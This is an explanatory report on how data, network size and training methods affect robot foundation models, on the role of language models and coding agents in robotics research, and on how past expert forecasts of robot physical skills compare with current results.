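The team pre-trained networks on different fractions of the 20,000 hours and gave each one the same post-training. It then tested them on storing shoes, packing a bag, organizing a table and tidying a sofa. All four tasks were in the post-training data, but the rooms and objects were new.

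| Handheld-gripper data | Parameters | Success in unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 billion | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 5.1 billion | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 5.1 billion | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 5.1 billion | 75% |
| 20,000 hours | 2.6 billion | 61% |
| 20,000 hours | 10.5 billion | 79% |

Pre-training helped most on the shoe task, where success rose from zero without it to 75% with all 20,000 hours. Across the four tasks, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25% as the data grew eightfold. Each doubling of the data therefore cut the failure rate by nearly a fifth, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3, close to Sartor and Thompson's average.

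The researchers also measured how well the networks predicted movements in recordings they had not trained on. With 2,500 or 5,000 hours of data, the error fell at first and then rose, a sign that the networks were memorizing their training data. Network size affected the error less than the amount of data did, so *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* concludes that data was the main bottleneck.

The robot tests support this conclusion less clearly. The last doubling of the data added 6 percentage points. Doubling the network from 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters added 14, and doubling it again added 4. The smaller differences could be due to chance. On the shoe task, the three networks scored 58%, 75% and 92%, which would match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts.

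### Unfamiliar tasks

To test how quickly the model learns, Xiaomi fine-tuned it on four tasks that were not in its robot data: packing a phone, loading a washing machine, refilling a printer and packing a box. After training on 36 hours of recordings in total, it succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 after fine-tuning on the same recordings. The largest improvement was in refilling the printer, where it succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 20% for the better of two older models. Each model had only ten attempts per task, and Xiaomi was testing its own product.

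Two simulated benchmarks show that robots still have much to learn. One of them, RoboCasa365, tests robots on kitchen tasks, some of which combine several simpler tasks. Its last category consists of combinations that were not in the training data.

| Model | Simple tasks | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| ABot-M0.6, the previous leader | 79.4% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
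| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 32.1% |

Xiaomi's model was hardly better than the previous leader at simple tasks, but it succeeded four times as often at new combinations of them. Evidently, a model that can do simple tasks can't always combine them, and even the best model failed at about two thirds of the new combinations.

On RoboDojo, which also tests precision, memory and open-ended instructions, Xiaomi's model succeeded only 13.93% of the time, though this beat the previous record of 8.80%. With open-ended instructions, it succeeded 3.58% of the time. It did poorly on the memory tasks (6.56%) partly because the version the team tested received only the current camera images, so it had no record of what had happened earlier.

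### From GEN-0 to GEN-1.5

Generalist AI trained its first model, GEN-0, on even more data, and reported in November 2025 that the model's errors followed a power law,

L = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the error in predicting the next action on a given group of tasks, D is the number of recorded movements used in pre-training, and D_c and α are constants fitted to those tasks. The company measured L after further training on 16 groups of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food, and more pre-training data lowered the error on all of them. Unlike the usual formula for language models, this one has no floor. It can't hold indefinitely, because people do the same task in slightly different ways and no model could predict every movement exactly.

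Better predictions also led to better results on real robots. In blind tests, where evaluators did not know which model they were testing, robots succeeded more often when their models had more pre-training data. The company saw this improvement even after fine-tuning on only 5.6 hours of task recordings. The highest success rates, up to 99% on some tasks, came from combining all the pre-training data with more than 550 hours of task recordings.

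GEN-1, from April 2026, needed far less task data. Generalist fine-tuned it with about one hour of robot data per task and reported these success rates:

| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Fold a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Pack a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pre-training helps, because Generalist compared GEN-0 with a version of the same model that had no pre-training. The rise from 64% to 99% is much weaker evidence that more data helps, because the company changed the data, compute and algorithms together. The dataset grew from 270,000 to about 500,000 hours. If failures fell with data as slowly as in Xiaomi's tests, the extra data would have reduced the failure rate from 36% to about 30%, not to 1%. Most of the improvement therefore probably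 came from the other changes, which included reinforcement learning, a new way of using human guidance and better methods for running the model.

Generalist also chose the tasks, and says GEN-1 did not reach 99% on all the tasks the company tried. On the tasks it showed, though, the robots worked for long periods without help. One folded more than 200 boxes in a row, taking about 12 seconds per box, compared with 34 seconds for GEN-0.

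The next model can learn a simple task from a single example. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes giving the model one recording of 3 to 12 seconds, much like putting an example in a chatbot's prompt. Without further training, the robot succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts across ten short tasks, such as opening a zipper or twisting the lid off a jar. After ten small adjustments to the network, based on 5 minutes of recordings per task, success rose to 83%. The adjustments changed the network's parameters by less than 0.15%, so most of the skill must have come from pre-training.

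These success rates are lower than GEN-1's, but GEN-1.5 had far less help with each task. It had been pre-training for more than eight months by then, and Generalist had changed the network's design and the algorithms during that time, so its results don't isolate the effect of data either.

### Do larger networks help?

Xiaomi and Generalist seem to disagree about how much network size matters. In Generalist's tests, networks with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as pre-training continued, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company concludes that a robot model must exceed a certain size to absorb so much data. In Xiaomi's tests, network size affected prediction error less than data did.

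The results are compatible because the companies tested different ranges of network size and data. Xiaomi's smallest network had 2.6 billion parameters, well above the size that stalled in Generalist's tests, and Xiaomi used 20,000 hours of recordings, less than a tenth of Generalist's 270,000. The shortage of data may account for most of the error at 20,000 hours, so enlarging the network changes little. It accounts for much less at 270,000 hours, where the limits of a small network become visible. Xiaomi's 2.6-billion-parameter network might also stall with that much data.

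A company that collects ten times as much data may need a larger network to benefit from it, and a larger network takes more compute to train and run. This would gradually use up some of the spare compute that large laboratories have for robotics. However, a robot that must react quickly can only run a network of limited size.

### Learning from video of people

Nvidia's *EgoScale* project tested whether larger amounts of ordinary video of people using their hands help train robots with five-fingered hands. Software estimated the wrist and finger positions in each video and converted them into movements of a robot hand with 22 joints. The researchers then pre-trained networks on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video and fine-tuned each on robot recordings, usually 100 per task.

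Their formula for the error in predicting human hand movements is

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

where D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, so the unit is probably thousands of hours. On that reading, the error fell from 0.024 to 0.015 as the data grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and each doubling lowered it by about 0.002. The formula fits the five measurements almost perfectly. It cannot hold forever, since the error would reach zero at very roughly 3 million hours.

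Robot performance improved along with the predictions. The average score on five tasks, including sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe, went from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. These scores are not success rates, because they give credit for partly completing a task. A robot that grasps a bottle and unscrews the cap but doesn't lift it off gets 0.6 out of 1. Each score comes from about 20 attempts per task.

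The video worked best with a small amount of closely matched data. The team recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks at the same kind of table, with the cameras in the same positions. After training on both the large video collection and the matched recordings, a robot learned to fold a shirt from a single robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and succeeded 88% of the time. Models that lacked either stage of training failed this test.

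Performance also depended on how the researchers represented hand movements. A model trained on wrist movements alone did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early. The same hours of video were much more useful once the training method could extract the finger movements.

In April 2026, Nvidia (2026) released GR00T N1.7, an open model with 3 billion parameters that uses the same human video. The previous version, N1.6, relied on a few thousand hours of teleoperation. Nvidia reports gains of 2% to 61% over N1.6 on four benchmarks. The company also replaced the underlying vision-language model and added about 8,000 hours of simulated data, so the human video may explain only part of the gains.

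### Does π0.7 generalize or recall?

Physical Intelligence has focused on making one model work in many situations. The company says that in April 2025 π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, and that in November 2025 π*0.6 learned to do tasks faster and more reliably through reinforcement learning. π0.7 followed in April 2026. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company attributes its progress to the training recipe rather than the network's design.

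The main change in π0.7's training was to label recordings by how well the robot did. Earlier models trained mostly on good demonstrations, to avoid copying mistakes. For π0.7, people rated recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the errors, and the labels also included the time taken. This let the model learn from failures and slow attempts too. When it controls a robot, its instructions specify fast work of quality 5 with no mistakes. π0.7 also trained on recordings of robots controlled by specialized versions of π*0.6, and matched those versions at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes.

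In the most surprising result, the robot could load a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person told it what to do at each step, even though Ai and colleagues had collected no demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato this way. After the team trained a second model on these spoken instructions, the robot could do the task by itself, without any new recordings of movements.

It is hard to tell whether the model worked out something new or recalled something similar, because nobody can check such a large dataset completely. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that, after a long search, the company's staff found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, as well as related recordings in the DROID dataset. The training data also included videos of people that showed similar appliances. When the robot received only the overall instruction, it made several false starts and completed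 only part of the task. These findings suggest that the model depended on familiar movements and on a person to put them in the right order.

There is also evidence that π0.7 does more than recall its training data. In that data, robots always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate tub. When told to do the opposite, π0.7 followed the instruction much more often than earlier models. Copying the most similar recording would have led to the wrong result. A second reversed task, moving food from a microwave to a fridge, worked well only when a world model supplied pictures of each intermediate goal.

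π0.7 also folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all the folding data came from other robots. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. The model grasped the cloth from straight above, which suited the large arms, whereas operators of the smaller robots often tilted the gripper. It had trained on other tasks with the industrial arms, so both the robot and the task were familiar, but not together.

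π0.7 seems able to recombine what it learned in training, but with limited reliability. It often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data and 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Video models showed a similar pattern in Kang and colleagues' experiments, handling new combinations of familiar objects far better than speeds outside their training range. Physical Intelligence ran all of these robot tests itself and acknowledges that it is difficult to measure how new its test instructions were to the model.

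After training on 5 minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl, GEN-1.5 used a dustpan to lift the block and tip it in. Generalist searched nearly 1.9 million recorded scenes and found nothing closely resembling this. But the search relied on written descriptions of the scenes, so it could have missed a similar movement in an unrelated task.

### Variety or volume?

The variety of training data seems to matter more when a robot faces a new task, while the amount seems to matter more when it has to do one task very reliably. The cleanest evidence for variety comes from π0.7. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the one without the most varied tasks did significantly worse on short, unfamiliar tasks.

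An earlier study supports this. According to Sartor and Thompson, Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that the variety of objects and rooms mattered more than the number of demonstrations. The exponents for variety were between 0.45 and 0.84, so ten times as many objects or rooms would reduce errors by 64 to 86%. The average exponent for data implies a reduction of only 47%, although the studies used different tasks.

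Generalist AI says that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, citing a comparison of eight pre-training datasets from different suppliers. But the prediction errors differed by at most 5%, and the comparison can't show that volume matters less because it leaves out the size of each dataset. In *EgoScale* and Xiaomi's tests, more hours probably also meant more tasks, rooms and objects, so some of the apparent benefit of volume may come from variety.

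The kind of variety also matters. In the Allen Institute's simulations, spreading the same number of demonstrations over more environments made little difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the π0.7 result, which concerns varied tasks rather than varied environments.

More recordings of a task still make a robot more reliable at it. GEN-0 did best with 550 hours of task recordings, even after pre-training on 270,000 hours of other activities. GEN-1 later reached 99% reliability on some tasks with about one hour of robot data, so better pre-training and algorithms can replace much of the task-specific data.

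Whether more data helps also depends on the training method. Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. Without labels for quality and speed, adding the worse recordings could make the robot worse at folding. With the labels, the robot kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell.

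## Using language models to control and train robots

Developers have put far more money and computing power into general language models than into robot models, so robotics would gain a great deal if progress in language models carried over to robots. A language model can plan a robot's work while other software controls its movements. A vision-language model can become part of the network that moves the robot. AI systems can also do some of the research that goes into training robots.

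### Planning the steps

In 2022, Google researchers presented SayCan, which let a language model choose among skills that a robot already had. The language model estimated how likely each skill was to be a useful next step. A second network, trained on robot experience, estimated the chance that the skill would succeed in the current situation. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and picked the skill with the highest result. Suppose somebody has spilled a drink. "Wipe the table" might get 0.5 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, because the robot has nothing to wipe with. The product is 0.05. "Find a sponge" might get 0.4 and 0.8, for a product of 0.32, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

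Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) point out in *RT-2* that these planners leave the movements to separate controllers, which gain nothing from the language model's knowledge. A better language model would choose better steps, but the robot would still grip the sponge the same way.

Google DeepMind still divides the work this way in its Gemini Robotics family. The latest planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2 ("embodied reasoning"), came out in July 2026. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the planner processes a continuous video feed, selects the next step and calls other software, such as a vision-language-action model or a navigation program, to carry it out. It then checks whether the step worked and can order another attempt. In one demonstration, it directed Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to fetch a snack.

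This planner benefits directly from progress in general models. The April 2026 version was a variant of Gemini 3.0 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (2026), and three months later ER 2 moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google tested both planners with a real robot, a simulated robot and a robot that a person steered remotely, and ER 2 did better with all three. The difference in the test with a human operator comes mainly from the planning, because a person can carry out most sensible instructions. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) says that the model also trained on extra data about robot tasks, so the newer Gemini may explain only part of the improvement.

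ER 2 is still unreliable at judging how far a task has progressed. It sorted video frames into five stages of completion with 57.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing. It did better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. But a robot pouring 50 milliliters a second would overfill the cup by about 50 milliliters if it stopped a second late. Google tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work.

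The movements come from a separate model, Gemini Robotics 2. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how the model made a humanoid walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. The model can also tie knots with a five-fingered hand. Parada acknowledges that the robots need to become faster and more precise, and *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) also notes that dexterity lags behind. In November, Google released a newer action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as more dexterous, reliable and safe.

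### Building the robot model on a vision-language model

RT-2, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, put the language model's knowledge into the network that controls the arm. To do this, Brohan and colleagues wrote movements as text. They divided the range of each part of a movement, such as the sideways shift of the gripper, into 256 numbered steps. If the range is 10 centimeters in either direction, one step is about 0.8 millimeters and 128 means roughly no movement. A vision-language model can then learn to answer "what should the robot do?" with a string of these numbers.

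The robot data came from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. The team fine-tuned the network on a mix of these recordings and the original web data. This worked better than using robot data alone, probably because the network lost less of what it had learned earlier.

The most important test used instructions that had no counterpart in the robot data. Some required recognizing symbols ("move apple to 3") or reasoning ("move the apple to cup with same color"), and others were in Spanish or referred to a person with glasses. Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier model trained on the same robot recordings. The two did about equally well on familiar tasks, but the best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often on the new instructions.

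RT-2 was also much larger, with up to 55 billion parameters compared with RT-1's 35 million. But size alone doesn't explain the result, because a 5-billion-parameter version without pre-training did very poorly with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. When both were pre-trained, the 55-billion-parameter version performed better in these conditions than the 5-billion-parameter one. The larger version made only one to three decisions a second, even on a cluster of data-center chips.

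RT-2 could work out that a rock would do as an improvised hammer and pick it up, but web data didn't teach it any physical skills beyond those in the robot recordings. A later Google model had a similar weakness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists average scores of 0.83 for familiar situations, 0.76 for new instructions and 0.54 for new actions, where 1 is a completed task.

Many robot developers have since built on vision-language models, but Generalist (2026) started about 99% of the parameters in its GEN-1 model from random values instead of taking them from an existing model. Generalist argues that vision-language training became popular in robotics because robot data was scarce, and calls it a "crutch" that a company with half a million hours of physical data may no longer want. Training from scratch also lets the company design the whole network for physical work.

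This is compatible with RT-2's results, because a network trained from scratch will do badly with recordings from one kitchen but may do well with half a million hours of them. But Generalist doesn't compare GEN-1 with an equally large model that starts from a vision-language model and trains on the same recordings, so its claim that training from scratch always works better with enough data and compute remains unproven. GEN-1's 99% success rates were on tasks such as folding boxes, which require little knowledge about the world, while pre-training on web data helped RT-2 most with unusual instructions. If Generalist is right, general models will matter less to this part of robotics as robot data accumulates.

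### Letting AI systems do the research

Language models can also help train a robot without being part of the finished controller. Eureka (2023) used a language model to write rewards for reinforcement learning in simulation. The model wrote a reward as a short program, a simulated robot practiced with it, and the model revised the program using statistics from the training. The simulator could run thousands of attempts a minute. If the task involved picking up a hammer, for example, the first program might reward the hand for being close to the hammer. If the statistics showed that the hand hovered there without gripping, the model could add a reward for lifting the hammer.

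Language models have also generated new tasks and objects for simulators (RoboGen, 2023), directed a group of mobile robots to collect data (AutoRT, 2024), and automatically labeled recordings for Xiaomi. As Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENPIRE*, earlier systems that improved themselves by trial and error did so in simulation or other software, where attempts cost almost nothing.

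ENPIRE, a project of Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, moved the trial and error to real robots. It used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on their own. Each of its eight stations had two robot arms, several cameras, a graphics card and a coding agent. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into 4-millimeter holes, seating a graphics card in a motherboard and cutting a zip tie.

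People first helped the agents build a way to practice without supervision. The agents wrote software that checked whether each attempt had succeeded and then put the objects back. For the zip tie, people supplied a few minutes of labeled examples, and an agent wrote a program that used two camera angles to check whether the strap had gone through the head. Limits on the robots' movements and grip force kept failed attempts from breaking anything.

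The agents then worked alone, reading research papers, changing the training code, trying the result on their robots and studying the failures. They shared a code repository, so they could copy whatever had worked at another station. The largest improvement in one run on the pin task, 10.8 percentage points, came from keeping a network close to the recorded demonstrations while it practiced by trial and error. Rajeswaran and colleagues had used much the same idea on a simulated hand in 2017. Adjusting the number of examples per training step added 0.9 points. In this run, at least, the agents seem to have gained most from applying known methods well.

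Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on three of the tasks, but they allowed the robot eight retries. If attempts were independent, a robot with only a 45% chance of success on each attempt would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. The retries are a useful test of whether the robot can recover from the mess left by its last attempt, but factory operators would still care how often the first attempt works.

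Using more robots shortened the research, but much less than proportionally. With eight robots instead of one, the block task took two hours rather than about five, and the pin task took about 40 minutes rather than more than an hour and a half. Total robot time on the block task therefore roughly tripled, from 5 to 16 hours. Robots stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or caught up on one another's work, and the language models' token use rose faster than the number of robots.

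All three coding agents the team compared solved a simulated version of the block task, but two failed on the real one, where friction and the block's movements varied between attempts. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

### Project Fetch

In August 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude could help people get an unfamiliar robot to work. It randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each team a four-legged robot and a day to make it fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet.

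Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) compared two teams, one with Claude and one without, as they tried to get a robot to fetch a ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team believed incorrect online advice and eventually needed a hint from the organizers. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

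Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* how Claude Opus 4.7 performed without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved each command. The four shared tasks in the table are the ones both human teams had finished. The fifth task was detecting the ball.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
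|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four shared tasks | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Time for all five tasks | did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Before the first experiment, Anthropic had found that Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. The company says it made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, so this is good evidence that a general model can become much better at setting up and programming a robot as a by-product of other training.

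The result is weak evidence about physical skill. Opus 4.7 could position the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back. People managed it with a hand controller by watching where the ball rolled and correcting. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it. The manufacturer's software handled the walking, and Ilie and colleagues didn't test whether Claude could write that kind of software. The size of the original advantage is also uncertain, because the original experiment had only two human teams, lasted one day and involved staff who used Claude every day at work.

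### Could frontier models let robotics skip its data problem?

In a post on the Substack newsletter ameliakmichael, Amelia Michael argues that frontier models might suddenly speed up robotics by reducing the need for robot data. Michael starts from the premise that robot progress is now only weakly tied to progress in frontier models. Robot developers mostly use small vision-language models to interpret commands and recognize objects. Physical Intelligence's π0 started from one with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix from one with 7 billion. Once such a model can reliably find the cup on the table, a better one doesn't make the robot's hand more skillful, so new frontier models haven't had a dramatic effect on robots.

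This holds better for movement than for robotics as a whole. Google's planner moved to a newer Gemini within months, Claude improved enormously at Project Fetch, and GPT-6.2 Astra doubled the previous best score on the robotics benchmark Ember-0. Michael acknowledges one exception, Waddle Labs, a startup that wants general-purpose agents to control robots by writing code or calling smaller action models. If many robot failures come from planning and programming, the connection between language models and robotics is already fairly strong, and some of the gains Michael expects later may be arriving gradually now.

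The next premise is that a sufficiently capable model could supply what robotics lacks. It might build simulators realistic enough that skills learned in them transfer to real robots, extract the missing movement data from existing video, or invent training methods that need less data. It might also control the robot directly, although a humanoid needs hundreds or thousands of corrections a second to stay upright. Michael thinks frontier models are more likely to start by making the high-level decisions and calling faster models for the movements.

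One objection is that some of the missing information may not exist in any form that a model could read. Video doesn't record how hard a hand grips. A model can write excellent simulation software and still lack a figure for how much a particular damp towel sticks to a particular table, because nobody has measured it. Michael accepts that advanced robots may need more real-world data, and that coding agents' failure to transform robotics so far may be a sign of this.

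The objection is weaker against new methods. Randomization already lets walking robots work without exact friction values. Better methods also don't always need more real recordings, as SuperMimic showed for humanoids and MolmoBot for robot arms. But so far, such successes mostly involve walking or rigid objects, and people invented the methods.

Michael concludes that robot skill could suddenly improve much faster than its past trend. If a new model could build a good enough simulator, a robotics company might train a highly capable robot soon after the model's release, without first collecting data for years. A scaling law fitted to teleoperation data would not predict this, because it describes only what happens when developers add more data of the same kind.

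Even then, someone would have to test the result on real robots, which takes time. ENPIRE's agents aimed for 50 successes in a row on the pin task, which is enough to show with 95% confidence only that the robot fails less than about 6% of the time. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 attempts without a failure, or five hours at a minute each. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 attempts takes about 300,000, which would keep one robot busy for seven months but 100 robots for only about two days. So testing would hardly delay a robot that folds shirts, but testing one that lifts patients out of bed would require a large fleet or a long trial.

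Research takes more time on physical trials than a final test does, because each failure may require a change and another round. Anthropic is uncertain how much this will slow AI systems down. In ENPIRE, the scarce resource was access to robots. Better agents could waste less of it and run more of their experiments in simulation, but they can't speed up a physical step such as sliding a pin into a hole.

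Michael also raises another reason there may be no jump. Companies are collecting robot data so quickly that ordinary training might produce very capable robots before frontier models can replace the data.

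## Past forecasts of physical skills, compared with what robots can do now

Researchers and companies have long predicted when robots would learn physical skills, and many of those dates have passed. The best-documented forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

### The AI Impacts surveys

For the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied (a 21% response rate). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738 responses from authors at the same two conferences (17%). For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts added four more publication venues, offered $50 per person and received 2,778 responses (15%).

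The surveys asked when certain tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. Half of the participants gave the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

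Three of the original tasks are physical. Robots have to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee, build any LEGO set from its instructions without specialized hardware, and beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers of city streets while running on two legs. The table shows when participants thought each task would have an even chance of being feasible. The last two columns include only participants who gave a number of years, as listed by the blogger Scott Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

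| Task | 2016 survey, all answers | 2016 survey, people who named years | 2022 survey, people who named years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | early 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 |
| Build any LEGO set | late 2024 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Win a 5 km race | early 2028 | 2026 | 2032 |

Each 2016 date comes from only about 30 people, and they were experts in machine learning, not necessarily in robots.

The 2023 survey added a fourth physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new home with no more information than an electrician would get. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants put this 17 years away, in 2040, and gave the other three tasks at least an even chance by 2033. The version published in 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the answers of participants who named years in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The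 date for the race moved about 3.5 years earlier, while the dates for laundry and LEGO hardly changed.

### Moving dates and the effect of wording

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for laundry became more than five years later and the date for running six years later, so in both years participants put laundry about five years away and the race about ten. Alexander suspects that people without a worked-out view choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, whatever the current date. This doesn't explain all the forecasts, since the LEGO date moved by only one year.

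Forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. People who gave probabilities for set periods usually predicted later dates than people who named years. In 2023, those who gave probabilities expected machines to outperform people at every task in 34 years, while those who named years expected it in 17. The effect is less consistent for individual tasks. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities who scored the 2016 forecasts, checked ten of them and found that giving probabilities led to later dates in five, the same date in three and earlier dates in two.

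Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even larger difference. The 2023 participants thought there was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't expect the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but one possible explanation they give is that people think of physical work when they picture an occupation but not a task. If so, the 2047 date is not much use as a forecast for robots.

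In a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 16 people estimated the chance that AI would be able to fold laundry within ten years. Their answers ranged from 10% to 100%, with a median of 55%. AI Impacts cautions that many questions in this survey were worded differently, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the other surveys.

### Fourteen tasks on a five-step scale

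A consistent account of what robots can do makes such forecasts easier to judge. Rivière and Denain (2026) provide one for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. For each of 14 tasks, they looked for the robot that did it best without human control and assessed that robot's reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places. These were their placings in February 2026.

| Stage | Tasks |
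|---|---|
| Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects such as keys; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory, with reasonable reliability | Sort packages on a conveyor belt; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
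| Pilot deployment | Carry a person through a large building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Pick and place varied items in a warehouse; navigate underwater |

Warehouse picking reached the top step partly because of Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm that moves items in and out of storage compartments. It handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't manage an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. But Amazon designed the workplace around the robot, which barely moves and works in an area without people.

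The closest demonstration to furniture assembly was a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that held planks in position while a person drove all the screws. It worked with only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

Laundry is in between. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder items such as jeans. Dyna Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels met the quality standard. Rivière and Denain still didn't count laundry as deployed, because towels are much more uniform than a family's clothes.

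Rivière and Denain identify transfer, or success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data, as the main bottleneck. A Physical Intelligence robot could unlock a door and a lockbox with a key, but the company didn't show it using any other lock. A factory can keep its parts and lighting the same for years, while a household buys new pans and moves its chairs. They consider speed less of a problem, although robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day does five hours' worth of human work.

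Since February, Xiaomi's results in unfamiliar rooms and π0.7's shirt folding with arms that had never folded shirts have strengthened the case that transfer is improving for the household tasks already in the middle of the scale. GEN-1 has also reached 99% on some tasks, and ENPIRE's robots have learned to seat a graphics card, but the developers trained them for those particular jobs. None of these results shows that robots can assemble unfamiliar furniture or cook a new recipe.

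*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's latest AI Index that humanoids fail at about 88% of household tasks. The contrast with GEN-1's 99% success rate shows how much success rates depend on the choice of tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early.

### Laundry, LEGO and wiring

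The 2016 participants were too optimistic about laundry. Alexander and Levermore both judged in 2023, a year after the median forecast date, that robots could not yet fold laundry like a store employee. The median forecast for a 90% chance of reaching this milestone was ten years, or mid-2026.

The main shortfall is speed. In Rivière and Denain's report, Dyna's robot folded napkins at about 60% of human speed and shirts at roughly 40 an hour. Other robots took about five times as long as a person for simple items and at least ten times as long for jeans. A more lenient judgment is possible because the survey asked only whether a top laboratory could do the task within a year. GEN-1 folds boxes almost three times as fast as its predecessor, so a similar speedup for clothes seems possible. The 2022 participants' date of 2027 may be about right.

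The dates forecast in 2016 for LEGO assembly have passed or are about to. Robots have built small things from LEGO bricks, including in Generalist AI's tests, but apparently no company has shown one that can build whichever set it is given from the printed instructions. That would require reading diagrams, planning hundreds of steps and pressing small parts together precisely. The task has much in common with furniture assembly, which Rivière and Denain placed on the lowest step.

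Robots are not forecast to wire houses until 2040. The closest task on Epoch AI's scale is connecting the cables inside a PC, which no robot had attempted in full. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. An electrician also has to drill through walls, pull cable through hidden spaces, and work in a building that looks different every day.

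Whether a skill counts as achieved often depends on the standard.

| Skill | Demonstration | Reliable performance | New objects or places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Yes | Yes for towels, less so for jeans | Some evidence from new homes |
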